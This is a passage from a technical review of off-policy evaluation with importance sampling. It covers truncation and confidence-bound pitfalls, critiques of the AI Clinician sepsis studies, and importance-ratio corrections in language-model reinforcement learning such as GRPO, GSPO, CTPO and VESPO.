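Suppose the first action in the running example is to give a drug that is toxic to patients who receive it at all ten decisions but harmless to everyone else. The target policy poisons $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7 per cent, of its patients. The behaviour policy poisons one in 1,024. Each poisoned patient in the log has a weight of 110, so the weighted count is correct on average. If the analyst truncates the weights at 10, the expected estimate falls to 1.0 per cent, and a larger log makes the analyst more confident in this wrong figure.

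The remedy is to count the patients who escape harm. Their weighted share averages 89.3 per cent, and truncation can only lower it. One minus a lower bound on this share is therefore a valid upper bound on harm. Truncating at 10 reduces the expected share to 72 per cent, which implies that the policy harms at most 28 per cent of patients. This is too pessimistic, but it is wrong in the safe direction. (Actions absent from the logs also lower the estimate of any non-negative quantity, so they have the same effect on benefits and harms as truncation.)

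Negative rewards cause the same problem without any truncation. In mountain car, each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches its goal, so the best possible return is zero. Most trajectory ratios are close to zero, which pulls the typical estimate towards zero and makes the policy look better than it is. In preliminary experiments for *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) found that importance sampling gave overconfident lower bounds until they rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. After rescaling, zero is the worst possible return, so small ratios make the policy look worse.

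### A catastrophe that the log does not contain

There is a 38 per cent chance that a log of 1,000 patients from the drug example contains no poisonings. In that case, every term in the weighted count is zero, so the estimated harm and its sample variance are also zero. An analyst who reports the estimate with its standard error would report zero harm with complete certainty, even though the policy poisons more than a tenth of its patients.

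In the drug example, the analyst would notice that the log contains no events. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes a harder-to-spot case in which a sample contains many examples of a rare event but misses those with the largest weights.

A log without poisonings does support an upper limit, but a much weaker one than zero. The target policy's harm rate is at most $W_{\max}$ times the behaviour policy's, because no weight exceeds $W_{\max}$. When $n$ independent patients show no harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the behaviour policy's rate is about $3/n$. The limit for the target policy is therefore

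$$110 \times \frac{3}{1000} = 0.33.$$

To lower this limit to 1 per cent, the analyst would need a log of about 33,000 patients with no poisonings. About 300 such patients would be enough if they had been treated under the target policy.

Counting unharmed patients also works better here. In a log without poisonings, their weighted share equals the average weight, which tends to be about 0.89 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this signal, because the share would be exactly 1.

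### Normal and bootstrap intervals

The bound in Theorem 1 is often much looser than necessary, so analysts may prefer approximate intervals. A normal-approximation interval extends a multiple of the standard error from the sample mean. A bootstrap resamples the log with replacement many times, recomputes the estimate each time, and sets the limits from the spread of these estimates. Both methods approach the stated coverage as the log grows, but neither guarantees it for a log of a given size.

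When the weights are heavy-tailed, approximate confidence limits err more often on one side than the other. Take one-sided normal limits for the weighted count of poisonings in a log of 1,000, each of which should be wrong 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is below the true harm rate whenever the log contains no poisonings, which happens in 38 per cent of logs. The lower limit is too high only when the log contains at least five, which happens in 0.3 per cent. The simplest bootstrap, which takes its limits directly from the sorted estimates, also gets the upper limit wrong in 38 per cent of logs. Approximate lower limits on a non-negative return can therefore be conservative on the same data that make upper limits on harm dangerously low.

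In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh call a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, such as a normally distributed sample mean. They measured how often 95 per cent lower bounds exceeded the true mean of a skewed gamma distribution, using 20 to 2,000 observations and 100,000 trials. The truncated bound never exceeded the mean. The error rate of Student's t-test was below 5 per cent in small samples and approached 5 per cent in larger ones. A bias-corrected bootstrap stayed near 5 per cent at all sample sizes.

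The gamma distribution is a mild test, however. Its standard deviation is 0.7 times its mean, and its skewness is 1.4. For the trajectory ratio after ten decisions of the running example, the corresponding figures are 4.5 and 15.5. Hanna and colleagues tested bootstraps on actual policies, with 400 trials on mountain car and 100 on a cliff-avoidance task. Error rates were close to or below 5 per cent except with very few trajectories. Their methods add a learned model of the environment to reduce variance, and they warn that an optimistically biased model would make the lower bound unsafe.

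An analyst can check the distribution of the importance ratios before relying on a normal approximation. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a tail parameter $k$ to the largest ratios. The ratios have finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5. The paper reports that convergence is impractically slow and error estimates are unreliable when the estimate of $k$ exceeds 0.7. Like the effective sample size, this estimate can miss a tail that the log does not contain.

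Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) prove in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that a bootstrap gives correct intervals with enough data and overlap, but say that these conditions often fail in practice. Later work recommends resampling whole trajectories, because resampling single transitions ignores the dependence within a trajectory.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new trajectories instead. The method estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from counts in the log, simulates many new logs under the behaviour policy, and re-estimates the target policy's value from each. It constructs the interval from the errors in these simulated estimates. The method can combine parts of different trajectories, but it needs a finite set of states and a log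 that contains every state-action pair the target policy uses. Its guarantee again applies to large logs.

In a small problem with ten decisions and 100 trajectories, the new method's nominal 95 per cent intervals were narrower than those from resampling whole trajectories (1.36 against 1.53), with similar coverage. The results were worse on a grid where a fall from a cliff costs 50 and every other move costs 1:

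| Trajectories | Coverage, whole trajectories | Width | Coverage, model-based | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 944 | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 99% | 67 | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 94% | 5.6 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 93% | 3.5 | 95% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the model-based intervals as more efficient but prone to low coverage in small samples. At 100 trajectories they were wider and less reliable, and at 200 they were equally wide but had lower coverage. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but coverage of 72 per cent is far below 95. One likely cause is that the model estimates the probability of any move absent from the log as zero, so no simulated log can contain it. The table does not separate intervals that were too high from those that were too low, and a deployment decision depends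 on that difference.

All these methods assume the target policy stays fixed. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) study policies that keep learning after deployment, in problems where actions do not affect later states. They find that standard confidence intervals for the average reward of such policies often have too little coverage. Their method fits a simulator of the rewards, runs the learning policy in it, and accounts for uncertainty in the fitted rewards when computing the interval.

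### Self-normalised lower bounds

Self-normalised importance sampling keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 whatever the weights, so a bound for it does not need truncation. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived such a bound for problems with a single decision, in which the policy sees some context and chooses one action. For any $x \ge 2$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$,

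$$V^\pi \ge B\,(\hat{v} - \varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

with negative quantities replaced by zero. Here $\hat{v}$ is the self-normalised estimate. The factor $B$, at most 1, corrects for its bias and shrinks as the two policies diverge. The last term allows for chance in which contexts the log contains.

The margin $\varepsilon$ depends on how much the estimate could change if the behaviour policy redrew a logged action. The analyst computes it by drawing new actions for the logged contexts and recalculating the weights, so it reflects large weights that the behaviour policy could have produced but that are missing from the log. The calculation requires the behaviour probabilities but no model of rewards. It does not carry over directly to long trajectories, because a different action would have led to different later states. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave that extension to future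 work.

The bound is conservative even in the easiest case, when the two policies are identical. With 10,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, the formula then subtracts about 0.09, while Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.012. The bound has an advantage when the weights are uneven. In a simulated problem with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, it was below the true value in all 100 repetitions, and at high confidence levels it was considerably tighter than three other bounds with finite-sample guarantees. Another method, based on empirical likelihood and guaranteed only for large logs, came much closer to the true value on average, but at high confidence levels its coverage fell below the stated level.

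The theorem's original proof contained an error, and a correction to the paper narrows the theorem to problems where, in each context, exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This condition holds in classification, where each item has one correct label, but not in a treatment decision where several drugs might work, or none.

### Testing many candidates on one log

Teams usually evaluate more than one policy, which raises the chance of approving a bad one. If a team tests 20 policies that are all slightly worse than the baseline, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false approval, the chance of at least one false approval is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Testing on the same log makes the errors dependent but does not remove the problem. The policy with the highest bound is likely to be one whose favoured trajectories happened to turn out well,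 and a bound for a single policy chosen in advance does not account for that selection.

If the team fixes a list of $N$ candidates before looking at the outcomes, it can test each at a failure probability of $\alpha/N$. The chance of any error is then at most $\alpha$, however dependent the tests are. In Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ becomes $\ln(N/\alpha)$, and in the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues, $x$ becomes $x + \ln N$. In the running example, the number of trajectories required rises from 15,000 to about 30,000 for 20 candidates and about 50,000 for 1,000. The correction is less reliable for normal and bootstrap intervals, because these approximations are worst in the extreme tails. With 1,000 candidates, each interval must be accurate at a failure probability of 0.005 per cent.

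Choosing by lower bound also tends to select better policies than choosing by estimate, because it penalises candidates with uncertain values. Kuzborskij and colleagues compared several methods for choosing among three policies, one of them nearly ideal, on classification problems. With 5,000 simulated records, choosing by their bound gave an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for choosing by a doubly robust estimate. On a real dataset of spoken letters, the figures were 0.90 and 0.21. On two other datasets, every bound was uninformative at 99 per cent confidence, so they lowered the level to 95 per cent. This is reasonable when comparing methods, but a team that did the same before deploying a policy would lose the guarantee it wanted.

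When an algorithm searches a continuous range of policies, it can't correct for the search by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of candidates, so Thomas and colleagues split the log in their policy-improvement paper. The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate that it predicts will pass, then tests that candidate once on the other four-fifths. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Holding a fifth of the data out of the test widens the main margin by about 12 per cent, however many policies the algorithm searches. On mountain car, the method with the truncated bound found an improvement from 900 trajectories.

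The guarantee holds only if the test data have not been used before. Testing a second candidate on the same four-fifths after the first has failed reintroduces the selection problem. Thomas and colleagues also propose a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive and keeps the old test data. They acknowledge that this may bias the weighted returns, but they expected the effect to be small. They measured error rates below 0.6 per cent on mountain car and zero on a grid task and a marketing task, though the marketing result comes from only ten trials.

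Computing bounds repeatedly as a log grows is another form of multiple testing. The marketing experiment computed bounds at 2, 5 and 6 million trajectories, each at 95 per cent confidence. A team that planned these three tests in advance could run each at a failure probability of 1.67 per cent, which would widen the main margin in Theorem 1 by about 14 per cent. With that correction, the bound of 0.077 at 2 million trajectories would probably have fallen below the baseline of 0.0765.

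## Sepsis treatment policies judged from hospital records

In the marketing experiment, a computer chose the advertisements, so the analysts could know every behaviour probability. Hospital records show what doctors did, but not how likely they were to do something else. The best-known attempt to value a policy from such records concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They vary widely in how much of each they give.

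### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They used up to 72 hours of each record, split into four-hour steps, so a trajectory has at most 18 decisions. They clustered the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The only reward comes at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

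To find a policy, they estimated the transition probabilities from 80 per cent of the Boston records, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times, and solved for the best action in each state. They did this 500 times with different samples and clusterings. They estimated each policy's value on the other 20 per cent by self-normalised importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest 95 per cent bootstrap lower bound on that value.

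On the outside records, the chosen policy had a median bootstrap value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. Using separate records was a strength, because Komorowski and colleagues had already used the first set to pick the best of 500 candidates. They concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

A conversion in Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, makes these values easier to judge. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the final reward comes after about $T$ steps, the value is roughly

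$$V \approx \gamma^T (100 - 200m).$$

With $T$ between 13 and 17, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 16 to 18 per cent, and the actual hospital mortality in the outside records was 16.4 per cent. By the same conversion, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of zero to 2 per cent. It is hard to believe that better doses of two existing treatments could prevent nearly every death from sepsis.

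The lower quartile of the bootstrap values was 84.3, which is also $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, the return of a single survivor with a full 18-step record. The match could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if a few such survivors had nearly all the weight in many of the resamples.

### How few patients have any weight

A deterministic target policy assigns one action to each state, so a patient whose treatment departs from it even once gets a weight of zero, as in the engine example. Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the AI Clinician paper, measured this effect before that paper appeared. They learned their own policy from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 3,855 patients at a time.

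| Target policy | Patients with non-zero weight | Their average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients, for comparison | 3,855 | 13 |

Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weight the effective sample size. The usual formula for effective sample size never gives a larger value. Patients with short stays also dominate the estimate, because each further decision is another chance for treatment to differ from the policy.

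Komorowski and colleagues knew of this problem and softened their policy before valuing it. The softened version takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the others 1 per cent of the time, so every patient has a positive weight. This adds very little information. In the outside records, patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58 per cent of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36 per cent of the time, which would make both match about a fifth of the time if the two were independent. Suppose, then, that doctors take the recommended action with probability 0.2 and spread the rest evenly over the other 24. The mean square of the one-step ratio is $1/0.2 = 5$ for the deterministic policy and

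$$\frac{0.99^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.01^2}{0.8} = 4.90$$

for the softened one. Over 13 decisions, the mean square of the trajectory ratio falls only from 1.2 billion to 0.94 billion.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later defence of the system, reports that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 per cent of the training patients had received the recommended action. This shows that the policy seldom recommends something doctors hardly ever do, but the data may still contain few whole courses of treatment like the policy's. Even if doctors took the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match the policy for 13 decisions. More patients match than this because doses tend to continue from one step to the next, but an analyst cannot work out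 how many from the per-state figures.

The 2018 paper's second argument did not use importance sampling. It was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against this difference for their own policy and found the same U shape. The curves looked much the same for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most dose levels are small on the scale of the plot, so mortality appears lowest near zero difference for almost any policy.

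### Why never treating can look best

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a result in the 2018 paper that should have been a warning. In most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Gottesman and colleagues had similarly found that never treating ranked above every other policy under one of their estimators. Jeter and colleagues attribute this to importance sampling. Patients who died despite intensive treatment lower the doctors' estimated value, but they get almost no weight in the estimate for a policy that would have treated them differently. A policy can therefore get a high estimate by differing from the doctors in difficult cases.

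A small example shows when this is right. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have mild sepsis, and 5 per cent of these die whether or not they are treated. The rest have severe sepsis, and 40 per cent of these die if treated and 60 per cent if untreated. Doctors leave half of the patients with mild sepsis untreated, but only 1 per cent of those with severe sepsis. Overall mortality is 12 per cent, and it would be 16 per cent if doctors treated nobody.

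If the record shows severity, importance sampling estimates mortality under never treating correctly on average, giving each untreated severe patient a weight of 100. But a log of 100 patients has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such patient, and the self-normalised estimate then averages 5 per cent mortality because it uses only mild patients. A much larger log corrects this. If the record does not show severity, all untreated patients get the same weight, and the estimate settles at 5.3 per cent however large the log is. Never treating would then appear to cut deaths by more than half, although it would actually increase them by a third.

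In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that the estimate for the zero-drug policy rests on the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. That is a good argument that the system did not simply learn to withhold treatment. But the estimate for a policy that treats more can also put most of its weight on unrepresentative patients. Checking whether this one did requires the weights and the condition of the patients who have them.

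Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one patient proves nothing. Both objections are fair as a defence of the AI Clinician itself, but Gottesman and colleagues found that their own learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Few such patients had gone untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence of how badly they would do without treatment.

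### Reasons for treatment that the record omits

Doctors see things that never reach the database, such as a patient's colour or a relative's account of the past week. If these affect both the dose and the outcome, the estimated behaviour probabilities are wrong in a way that depends on how ill the patient was. This error can bias every ratio on the trajectory. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical calculation can show that the records contain all such factors, so the analyst has to rely on clinical knowledge.

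The analyst can also create the problem while preparing the data. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who receives a vasopressor and recovers, all within four hours. The summary for that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated a patient who did not need it. The summary then omits the true reason for the action and already includes its effect. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. In their 2018 paper, they also acknowledge an error in the other direction, since the model used some laboratory values that the doctors would not yet have seen.

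Even with the measurements fixed, the definition of the state strongly affects the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. Changing the clusters also changes the estimated behaviour probabilities, and therefore the evaluation.

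### Errors in the estimated probabilities

The trajectory ratio multiplies the errors in the estimated probabilities. If each estimate is 10 per cent too low, the ratio after 13 decisions is too large by a factor of $(1/0.9)^{13} = 3.9$. Self-normalisation removes an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that differs between patients, such as underestimating how often doctors give high doses to the very ill. Errors that are independent from step to step partly cancel, but with a typical error of 20 per cent at each step, the ratio is still typically wrong by a factor of about two after 13 steps.

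In their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues tested this sensitivity directly by holding the target policy fixed and valuing it with 500 different estimates of the doctors' policy, each from a different clustering of the training data. The lower bound for the AI Clinician was above the upper bound for the doctors with 66.4 per cent of these estimates. With the other third, the claim of a reliable improvement would have failed. A bootstrap that resamples patients but holds the behaviour probabilities fixed omits the uncertainty in estimating the doctors' policy.

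More flexible models do not remove the difficulty. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, trained several models to predict which of the 25 actions a doctor would take, using continuous measurements instead of clusters. The models scored up to 0.94 on the training patients, where 1 is perfect classification, but at most 0.48 on new ones. Low scores on new patients may reflect doctors treating similar patients differently, but the gap between the scores suggests overfitting. An overfitted model gives the actions in its training data probabilities that are too high, so an analyst who evaluates a policy on those same patients will get ratios that are too small.

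### Checking the weights through covariate balance

For a single treatment decision, medical statisticians routinely check their estimated treatment probabilities by weighting each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment they received, then comparing the treatment groups. If the probabilities are right, the weighted groups should have similar average ages, blood pressures and other pre-treatment characteristics, as in a randomised trial. This is called covariate balance. Imbalance suggests that the probability model is wrong or that the records omit a reason for treatment.

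Spear and colleagues applied the idea to sepsis records with up to 18 steps, comparing patients who received different sequences of treatment. Weighting improved the typical balance for the first three steps on training patients, but only for the first two on test patients. Restricting the actions to five fluid doses extended this to four steps on test patients. After that, the weights were so variable that the check could not distinguish a bad probability model from noise, and some variances were too large for the computer's number format.

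When Spear and colleagues applied the usual remedies, capping or self-normalising the weights, balance seemed to improve at every step, but this was misleading. At late steps, nearly every weight had reached the cap. When all the weights are equal, they cancel, and the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Self-normalisation has a similar effect when few patients follow each sequence. If only one does, dividing by the sum of the weights gives that patient a weight of 1, whatever the estimated probability.

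The failures are harder to interpret than Spear and colleagues suggest. They compare their statistic with the customary limit of 0.25, which is meant for differences divided by a standard deviation, but they divide by a standard error. With perfect balance and a large sample, such a statistic has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so a well-run randomised trial would fail too. They do caution that the limit may not apply to their statistic.

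The second feature is more serious. Their derivation assumes that correct weights make a patient's state at a later step independent of the earlier treatments, which is false if the treatments work. In the earlier well-or-ill example, everyone who takes the first action is well at the next step and everyone who takes the second is ill, and correct weights preserve that difference. Some of the imbalance after the first step could therefore be the effect of the drugs. A valid check would compare patients who had the same treatments before the step in question and different treatments at that step, which would leave even fewer patients in each comparison.

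### The estimators in a 2026 study

Later work has kept the same estimators. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SepsisAgent, a language model that tries out doses on a learned patient simulator before recommending one. They estimated its value on 725 held-out patients from a newer version of the Boston database, along with the values of other policies, including their own version of the AI Clinician.

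| Policy | Doubly robust | Self-normalised | Per-decision self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The AI Clinician is almost twice as good as the doctors by one estimate and slightly worse by another. The doctors' row is the most informative because their policy generated the data, so every ratio is 1 and all three columns should be close to the average return. Wu and colleagues' reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, plus smaller rewards when measurements improve. A third of the patients in the full dataset died, which gives an average of about 5.1. The first two columns agree with this, but the third is twice as large.

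The printed formula for the third column can explain the discrepancy. It averages the reward at each step over only the patients whose records last that long, then adds up these averages. Suppose half the patients finish after one step and half after two, and each earns 1 at the end. The average return is 1, but the formula gives $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Patients who have finished should stay in the average with a reward of zero. SepsisAgent's 23.40 is also well above 15, the amount the final rewards would contribute if every patient survived.

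If the final reward accounts for most of the value, the other two estimates imply that SepsisAgent would reduce mortality from 33 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. The results include no confidence intervals or effective sample sizes. If the share of patients with non-zero weight were the same as for Gottesman and colleagues' deterministic policy, the estimate for 725 patients would depend on about five of them. Wu and colleagues state that the system is for research only, not clinical decisions.

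### Prospective evidence

None of these estimates comes with outcomes for patients whom doctors treated on a system's advice. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and say that it needs prospective testing. As one check of their model, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' usual choices, but those outcomes are already in the data and can be measured without off-policy evaluation.

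*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how advice from an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments changes the treatments critical care physicians choose, and used expert ratings to judge those choices. It only estimated the difference in value between the recommended treatments and the original doctors' policy, using held-out patients.

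A small trial could test the original AI Clinician estimate because the implied benefit is so large. If the policy reduced mortality from 16.4 to 2 per cent, a trial with fewer than 100 patients in each arm would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more believable reduction of two percentage points with the same probability would require about 5,000 in each arm.

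## Products of ratios over language-model outputs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the answer is a trajectory with one decision per token. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. In most training on mathematics, the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. Answers to hard problems can run to thousands of tokens, so the horizon is much longer than in the hospital or marketing logs.

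Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the visit-frequency ratio equals the product of ratios. Jiang and Li proved their lower bound on variance for tree-shaped problems like this one. The bound is small here because adding a token to a text is not random, but attaining it would require knowing the expected reward of every partial answer.

### Why training needs a correction

Reinforcement learning improves a model by generating answers, scoring them and making the tokens in good answers more likely. Let $J$ be the new policy's mean reward, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens with reward $R$, and $w_t$ the one-step ratio at token $t$. If an older policy $b$ wrote the answers, the gradient of $J$ is

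$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_b\left[w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T\; R\; \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The answers seldom come from the exact model being trained. As Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPO*, developers usually split a large batch of answers into parts and update the model after each part, so the later updates use answers from an outdated copy. The difference grows in systems that generate answers and train at the same time. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe how one program generates the answers quickly while another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical.

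Correcting a gradient and estimating a value from logs use the same ratios, but the acceptable errors differ. In training, the two policies are nearly identical, a biased step can still improve the model, and developers can test the result by generating new answers. In evaluation, the two policies may be entirely different models, and the weighted average is the reported value, so any bias in the average is an error in the result.

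### The effect of length

Suppose the chi-squared divergence is 0.001 per token, a typical difference of about 3 per cent in a token's probability. By the second-moment formula for independent steps, the mean square of the product is $1.001^T$. The table treats the logarithm of the product as normally distributed. Its last column gives the large-sample effective size of a batch of 4,096 answers, the number that *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates at a time.

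| Tokens | Mean square of the product | Median product | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.61 | 1,500 |
| 8,000 | 3,000 | 0.018 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.007 | 0.2 |

A per-token difference between policies that hardly matters at 1,000 tokens makes the full product useless at 10,000. In practice, the chi-squared divergence per token may be smaller than 0.001. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues limited products to between 0.5 and 5, the limits affected up to 20 per cent of late tokens. At a divergence of 0.001, about three-quarters of the products would be below 0.5 after 4,000 tokens, so the policies in that experiment were probably closer together.

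### What each correction keeps

Developers have not settled on one weight. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *EPIC* that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO, which has a separate ratio for each token, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, which has one length-normalised ratio for the whole answer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues developed CTPO.

| Method | Weight at token $t$ | What it keeps | Bias it accepts |
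|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $w_t$ | Change in the current token | Earlier tokens follow the old policy |
| Full product | $W = w_1 \cdots w_T$ | Change in the whole answer | None |
| GSPO | $W^{1/T}$ | Average change per token | Weights are almost equal |
| CTPO | $w_1 \cdots w_t$ | Change up to the current token | Later tokens follow the old policy |
| VESPO | $W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1-W)}$ | Answers with $W$ near 1 | Large and small products count for little |
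| EPIC | $(w_1 \cdots w_t)^{1/t}$ | Average change so far | Weights are almost equal |

GRPO, GSPO, CTPO and EPIC also clip their ratios. Clipping stops an answer or token from changing the policy further once its ratio leaves a set range, but it adds its own bias.

Han and Hu show that GRPO's unclipped ratios give an unbiased gradient for a different objective, in which the new policy chooses each token but the old policy still generates the partial answer before it. In the earlier example of a drug that works only when given twice, using only the second decision's ratio fails for the same reason.

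GSPO's root removes nearly all the variation between weights. If two answers of 10,000 tokens have products of 0.01 and 100, their correct weights differ by a factor of 10,000, but GSPO's weights are 0.9995 and 1.0005. Shen and colleagues also point out that GSPO gives answers of different lengths the same weight if their average change per token is the same. If every one-step ratio is 1.001, GSPO's weight is 1.001 at any length, while the product is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and 22,000 after 10,000.

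The cumulative ratio in CTPO applies per-decision weighting to the gradient. In the example above, its mean square at token 4,000 of an 8,000-token answer is about 55, compared with 3,000 for the full product. The two are equal at the last token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if each token has its own advantage, a measure of how much better than average the new policy would do after choosing that token. Their implementation gives every token in an answer the same score, based on the final reward. That reward also depends on later tokens, which were sampled from the old policy, so the proof does not cover the method they tested.

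Li and colleagues start from an exact identity for the difference between two policies' values:

$$J(\pi) - J(b) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_1 \cdots w_t\; A^b(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $A^b$ is the old policy's advantage. EPIC uses the cumulative product to decide which tokens to clip, but the weight in the gradient is the product's $t$-th root. Li and colleagues take the root because the raw product caused spikes in the gradient. The deployed weight is therefore close to 1 on long answers, as GSPO's is, and the identity no longer holds for it.

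VESPO keeps the full product but damps it smoothly. For answers that score above average, Shen and colleagues set $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$. A product of 1 then gives a weight of 1, a product of 2 gives 0.20, and a product of 5 gives 0.0002. No answer's weight exceeds about 1.2, which limits the variance, but the answers that importance sampling would weight most heavily contribute almost nothing to the update. In the 10,000-token example, only about 16 per cent of answers have a product between 0.1 and 2, so VESPO would learn from a small part of the batch.

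### Training experiments in 2026

Each of the three papers reports training Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and compares its own method with GRPO and GSPO. Shen and colleagues also trained a Llama model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks and training set-ups differ between papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

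| New method | Model | GRPO | GSPO | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTPO | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| CTPO | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| VESPO | Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| VESPO | Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.4 | 60.9 |
| VESPO, 8 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.0 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| VESPO, 64 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.6 | 47.6 | 61.8 |
| EPIC, 8 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.7 | 32.8 | 39.3 |

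The new method does best in every row, but not always because of the ratio. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with the cumulative ratio and a fixed clipping range, it scored 55.7, almost the same as GSPO's 55.5. The rest of the gain came from widening the clipping range in proportion to the square root of the token's position, the rate at which the spread of the product's logarithm grows. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

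The EPIC experiments also included CTPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the per-token ratio. Averaged over three training runs, DAPO scored 35.5, CTPO 34.0, and GSPO 32.8. This suggests that removing bias from the ratio was not what mattered most, since CTPO should otherwise have beaten DAPO.

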